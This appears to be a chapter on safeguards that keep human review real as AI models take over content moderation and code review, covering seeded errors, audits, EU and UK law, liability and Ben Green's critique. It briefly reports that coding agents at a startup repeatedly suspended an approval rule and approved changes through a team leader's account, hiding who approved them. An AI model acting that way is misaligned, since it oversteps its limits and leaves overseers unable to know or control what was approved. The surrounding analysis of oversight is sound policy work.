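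The platform in the example could plant 200 posts a month among the 20,000 that people still judge. If reviewers caught 176, their true catch rate for such posts would probably be between 83 and 92 percent. This would cost $1,100 a month if each post cost $5 to prepare and 50 cents to review. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real errors, and the model's 40 mistakes from the parallel month would make a good first stock. The system has to discard the verdicts on planted posts before they affect a real account, and keep them out of the training labels and published statistics.

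Like the planted flaws in red-teaming, seeded errors show whether reviewers are attentive, but not whether they would recognise something new.

These checks can also lapse without anyone deciding to stop them. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports. Because of software problems, some new X-ray machines ran for long periods with the planted images switched off. Many older machines could not upload their results automatically, and some airports did not send them in by hand. In 2013, 14 percent of airports reported no results at all, and the TSA had no regular process for detecting the gaps. It later carried out GAO's recommendation to collect complete results.

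### Who runs the checks

GAO also describes how an organisation can get misleading results when it tests itself. Local TSA staff ran covert tests in which people tried to carry forbidden items past the screeners. In 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, and the screeners did worse than the local results had suggested. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Small airports in particular struggled to find testers whom the screeners would not recognise, so the local results could have been too good even if nobody had cheated. The gap between the local and contractor results narrowed after headquarters began discussing the contractor's findings with the airports more often.

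Somebody outside the platform's moderation team should therefore draw the audit sample at random from a complete list of the model's decisions. If the moderation team draws it, even an exclusion that looks sensible, such as leaving out posts under appeal, can remove many of the errors from the sample.

The auditors' pay matters because a few judgments can decide the outcome. If a week's audit finds 18 errors and the auditors reclassify three borderline ones as acceptable, the week passes. Auditors whose bonus depends on the savings of $84,000 a month will be tempted to excuse borderline errors. Paying them for each error they find would tempt them to be too strict. A fixed salary avoids both problems, and for $200 a month outside readers could recheck 100 of the audited posts to see whether the auditors have become lenient. Similarly, the cancer charities and government that funded the Swedish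 trial had no part in the analysis, and the researchers confirmed cancers from tissue samples.

Someone also needs the authority to stop a rollout before the audit count reaches its limit, for instance after a missed threat leads to violence. That person should not report to the manager whose budget benefits from the cut. Managers may have good reasons to override the automatic trigger, but each exception should have a named approver, a written reason and an expiry date. At Bashi AI, the startup in the code review example, agents repeatedly suspended the approval rule under an emergency procedure.

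If the platform uses a second model to help with auditing, it should test whether that model misses the same violations as the first. Models from the same developer are more likely to, but the platform should test the pair whoever developed them. Suppose the platform gives both models 200 known violations and each misses 20. If their errors are independent, they should both miss about two. If they both miss eight, the second model catches only 12 of the first one's 20 misses instead of 18. The second model could still help auditors find errors, but people should make the judgments that determine the official error rate.

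### What each safeguard preserves

Human reviewers decide cases, measure errors, supply labels, notice new kinds of failure and answer to the people affected. Each safeguard preserves only some of these functions:

| Safeguard | What it preserves | Cost in the example | How it could become nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | A standard for measurement | A few days of staff time | Managers loosen the limit whenever the model misses it |
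| Parallel month | Measurement, labels, noticing | $6,000, plus $84,000 in delayed savings | Reviewers see the model's verdicts and copy them |
| One category at a time | Human decisions in the other categories | Slower savings | The company defines a category so broadly that it covers most of the queue |
| People keep likely threats | Deciding, labels | $10,000 a month | Engineers adjust the routing until hardly any posts reach people |
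| Weekly audit | Measurement, labels, some noticing | $4,000 a month | Auditors skim the posts |
| Automatic restoration | Deciding, when the model fails | About $250,000 for a three-month reserve | Exceptions become routine, or no reviewers are left |
| Seeded errors | Careful deciding, measurement of reviewers | $1,100 a month | Reviewers learn to recognise the planted posts |
| Outside recheck of audits | Measurement | $200 a month | The company chooses which posts the outsiders see |

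Auditors can still easily miss new kinds of failure, because they read only one in 90 of the model's decisions. They will notice more of them if their form lets them report that a post fits none of the categories, and if someone has to respond to those reports.

None of these safeguards makes anyone answerable to users. Even at a 2 percent error rate, the model would get about 3,600 posts wrong every month. If the platform spent $5 per appeal on a person who read the explanation, could reverse the decision and gave reasons, 2,000 appeals a month would cost $10,000 and leave more than $70,000 of the savings. Appeals exist in name only if that person has 30 seconds per case or just sends a reply written by the model.

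## Rules that require a person in the process

A company can drop voluntary safeguards when it needs to save money, and its competitors may never adopt them, but a law can bind all of them. Legislators can require a human decision, give people a right to appeal to a person, make companies publish figures, require outside audits, or make companies pay for harm. Companies can comply with several of these rules while keeping human review nominal.

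### Requiring a human decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to a general ban on fully automated decisions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them, as the refusal of a loan can. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

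The word "solely" seems to let a company escape the rule by having an employee sign off on the result. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally makes the decision.

The European Commission has since proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that governments postponed a vote on the wider package, scheduled for 29 June 2026, because they disagreed about its content.

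Britain has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets companies automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them object, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The act defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so a signature alone should not count.

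Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it, override its output and stop it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that this requires a person to be able to override the system but doesn't require anyone to be present. Companies that use such systems must assign this oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the act also generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

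None of this applies yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines first. Much of the review that companies are now automating will also fall outside Article 14, because content moderation is not on the act's list of high-risk uses and the rules for general-purpose models don't require human oversight.

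### Whether an AI can be the second reviewer of code

Payment companies must follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Version 4.0.1 requires them to review custom software for vulnerabilities before release, but the review can be manual, automated or both. If a company reviews code manually, the reviewer must know secure coding and can't be the code's author, and management must approve the result. These conditions don't apply to automated review, so a company that replaces its human reviewers with an AI model no longer needs an independent reviewer, even if the same model wrote the code. An authorised person must still approve changes to live systems, but that person doesn't have to read the code.

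SLSA is a voluntary framework for protecting software from tampering. At its highest level for source code, version 1.2 (2025) requires two trusted persons to agree to every change to a protected branch, and it defines a trusted person as a human. An organisation can exempt a trusted robot's changes from review, but only if no single person can control what the robot does. A coding agent that follows one engineer's instructions would seem to fail that condition.

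An AI approval can satisfy GitHub's settings and PCI DSS's review requirement without satisfying SLSA's highest level. SLSA's stricter rule depends on records that accurately show who approved each change. At Bashi AI, agents approved changes through their team leader's account, so an auditor who saw only the account names would have counted two people.

### A right to appeal to a person

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets platforms automate their first decisions but limits automation on appeal. According to the text published by the Council of the European Union, users have at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and platforms must not make them solely by automated means. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up, so the right covers some missed violations as well as wrongful removals.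 Small companies are generally exempt.

The act requires "supervision" but sets no minimum time and doesn't specify how much of each case the person must examine. An employee who works 160 hours a month has almost five minutes for each of 2,000 complaints, but less than three seconds for each of 200,000.

The duty also does little for users who can't explain what went wrong. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, partly because users had difficulty explaining their objections and supplying evidence (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta denies breaking the law and says it has changed its appeals process since the act took effect (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have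 breached DSA*).

Users who lose a dispute with a platform can take it to an independent body certified by a national regulator. This costs them little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if they win. The body's members can't earn more by favouring one side, but the platform doesn't have to follow their decision.

The fees give platforms a small incentive to make fewer mistakes. In the earlier example, an escaped error costs the firm $20 and society $100. If each dispute cost the firm $100 and users disputed one error in 1,000, the firm's loss per error would rise by only 10 cents. Users would have to dispute 80 percent of errors to close the gap between private and social loss.

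Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to run an easy-to-use complaints procedure and to take appropriate action, such as restoring a post they wrongly removed as illegal. Unlike the DSA, it doesn't require a person to take part in the decision. In its codes of practice, the regulator Ofcom recommends, for example, that services which automatically match uploads against known child-abuse images have people check an appropriate proportion of the matches. A platform can depart from the codes if it meets its duties in another way. In June 2025 Ofcom also proposed that more services use automated detection, so British regulation pushes platforms towards automation as well as restraining it.

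### Publishing accuracy and staffing

Under the DSA, platforms must report how they use automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms must do this every six months and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. They must also publish how many people moderate in each language and what qualifications they have.

These are some of the figures an outsider would need to spot a neglected language. In *Human Resource Management in Social Media Content Moderation*, Núñez-Cansado and Quintana Gómez used the staffing reports to show that the number of moderators differs widely between languages. But the duty covers only the EU's official languages, so a platform doesn't have to report how well its model handles Arabic or Turkish, which millions of people in the EU speak. A headcount also doesn't show whether moderators have time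 to read what they approve.

The accuracy duty is weaker than it looks because the act doesn't define accuracy, so a platform can publish the share of removals that survive appeal and leave out how many violations it misses. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, also found that significant problems remain with the reports and the public database of moderation decisions. The Commission has since introduced common templates for the reports, which should at least make them easier to compare.

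Regulators could require platforms to estimate missed violations without imposing huge costs. Suppose a platform leaves up a million posts. A classifier marks 50,000 of them as somewhat suspicious, and 2 percent of those are violations, compared with one in 10,000 of the other 950,000. If auditors read 2,000 posts at random, they will find about two violations, and their estimate of the total will be very rough. If they instead read a random 850 of the suspicious posts and 1,150 of the others, and weight the results by the size of each group, the margin of error falls by half. Without separating the groups, they would have to read four times as many posts to get the same precision.

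### Outside audits

The largest platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can't charge a fee that depends on the result, and can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. A platform that gets anything less than a clean opinion has a month to adopt a plan, and must justify rejecting any recommendation. All of the largest platforms also need a compliance department separate from their operations, whose head can't be removed without approval from the company's top management body.

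The DSA's rules on auditor independence are strong, but the auditor checks whether the platform met its legal duties, and the DSA sets no maximum error rate. A platform with an inaccurate model could therefore get a clean opinion if it reported the model's accuracy honestly and ran its appeals properly.

The duty to assess risks may do more to prevent premature staff cuts. The largest platforms must assess systemic risks every year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider their moderation systems and differences between languages. Replacing most human reviewers with a model could well qualify, though the act doesn't mention staff cuts. Platforms must keep the supporting documents for three years and hand them over on request, so EU regulators can demand the kind of evidence that TikTok did not give British MPs.

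Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, will soon face audits too. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor can establish whether a developer ran the tests it promised and who approved the release, but will find it much harder to judge whether testers searched long enough for unknown dangers. And because the audits are annual, a developer that releases a model every three months may release several to the public before the next audit.

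The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The evaluators could examine a model before its release, and their pay would not depend on the company's launch date. Without enough skill and computing power to run their own tests, they would mostly be reading the company's test results. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

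### Making companies pay for harm

Liability leaves companies free to choose between people and models, but makes them pay if they choose badly. Kretschmer and colleagues prefer it to mandatory human oversight, partly because companies can game procedural rules. They would divide liability according to who can prevent the problem. If a country redesigns its licence plates, the developer of a plate-reading system for car parks should have to update it. If a driver gets in with a fake plate, the operator should bear the loss. For systems that keep learning from their users, the developer and operator should share liability for manipulation. Both should also have to correct unlawful results quickly, and the developer should not be able to pass this duty on by contract.

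The EU has adopted only part of such a system. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and makes producers pay when defects cause injury, property damage or some data loss. A wrongly removed post usually causes none of these. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for victims to prove their case, but the Commission withdrew it from its work programme in February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that no successor is planned.

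Proof matters because a company pays only for the harm that victims can trace to it. If courts made the firm in the worked example pay for one in ten of the losses it causes others, its loss per error would rise from $20 to $28. Its break-even error rate would fall from 4.2 to 3.0 percent, still far above the break-even rate for society, 0.83 percent.

EU law also directly limits platforms' liability for illegal posts. A platform isn't liable for a post it doesn't know about, but it can become liable if it receives a clear report and fails to act quickly. This gives platforms a reason to remove reported posts hastily and little reason to look for unreported ones. Regulators can fine platforms that break their duties up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover under the DSA and 10 percent of worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act. But those duties concern a platform's systems and procedures,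 so a single wrong decision will rarely lead to a fine.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would make red-teaming more valuable to them, because a missed danger could cost them a great deal, though their losses would be limited to the company's assets.

### Green's case against human-oversight mandates

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that require it and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore give governments a false sense of security about faulty or controversial algorithms, and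 let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

Suppose a city will accept a benefits algorithm only if at most 5 percent of final decisions are wrong, and the algorithm gets 10 percent wrong. The vendor promises that caseworkers will check every decision. The city approves the system because it expects them to catch 60 percent of the errors, which would lower the final error rate to 4 percent. If they catch only 10 percent, the final rate is 9 percent. The city would have rejected the algorithm without the promise of human oversight. When a family wrongly loses its benefits, the city can also blame the caseworker who signed off on the decision.

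Experiments support the first part of the argument. Green and Chen asked people in a 2019 experiment, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), to assess the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. Those who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. The participants were online workers, not judges, but judges and officials face difficulties of their own. According to Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025), Green told the Financial Times that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

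Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

One reply is that a better mandate can avoid the problem. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person who must take part in every decision from one who monitors the system and can step in. Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require the first, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, which the second can provide. A few people with good monitoring and the power to stop a system may protect the public better than thousands who approve decisions one by one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests combining the two and reserving individual approval for high-value cases and vulnerable people.

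This answers Green only if somebody tests whether the oversight is effective. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that regulators will choose something between checklists and experiments. A checklist can confirm that the system has a stop button and that the staff were trained, but measuring whether they notice errors requires an experiment, which takes time and expertise. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* adds that regulators would have to decide how effective oversight must be, when nobody agrees on what counts as safe enough.

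Appeals are a better reply to Green because much of the evidence against oversight comes from people who see the same information as the algorithm, plus its answer. A moderator who hears an appeal may learn that the post was a joke between friends, information that was not available to the model. Green's proposal also suits a city that buys one system for ten years better than a platform that changes its model every few months. But its central demand, evidence that the human check works, applies equally to companies.

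### One platform under two rules

The platform in the earlier example of staged reduction receives 200,000 harassment reports a month in one language, and its model gets 2 percent of them wrong. Suppose one law requires a person to approve every decision, while another allows any arrangement in which outside audits show that no more than 3 percent of decisions are wrong.

Under the first law, the platform can pay 50 cents for a careful review that catches 60 percent of the model's errors, or 5 cents for a glance that catches 5 percent. Under the second, people judge the 20,000 reports most likely to contain threats, with an error rate of 3 percent, and the model decides the rest. (These figures are again invented.)

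| | Required reviewer, careful | Required reviewer, nominal | 3% limit with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost | $102,000 | $12,000 | $16,000 |
| Wrong decisions per month | 1,600 | 3,800 | 4,200 |
| Wrong decisions if the model's error rate doubles | 3,200 | 7,600 | 7,800, falling to 6,000 once people take over |

Either kind of review satisfies the first law, so a platform that wants to save money will choose nominal review. It then has no audit to detect when the model gets worse. Under the second law, audits reveal the problem and people take over.

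But careful review produces by far the fewest errors. It costs $86,000 a month more than the audited arrangement and prevents 2,600 more errors, or about $33 per error. If an error costs society $100, careful review is worth the extra cost, and the 3 percent limit is too lax. If reviewers also overturn 1 percent of the model's correct decisions, however, careful review leaves 3,560 errors, and preventing each additional error costs about $134, more than the harm it avoids. A legislator therefore needs to know how reviewers behave to tell which law is better.

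A third law could require human reviewers and test them. For example, auditors could plant errors, and the law could require reviewers to catch at least half of them, which would make review in name only illegal. This law would suit decisions where the public wants a person involved whatever the average error rate, such as closing someone's account or reporting them to the police.

An outcome limit works only if auditors can tell which decisions were wrong. Auditors can do this for most harassment reports, though a separate limit for credible threats would need its own tests. No one can set a limit on a new AI model's dangers before anyone has described them, so the law has to regulate the search for those dangers by specifying who must have access to the model, for how long, and who can stop the release.
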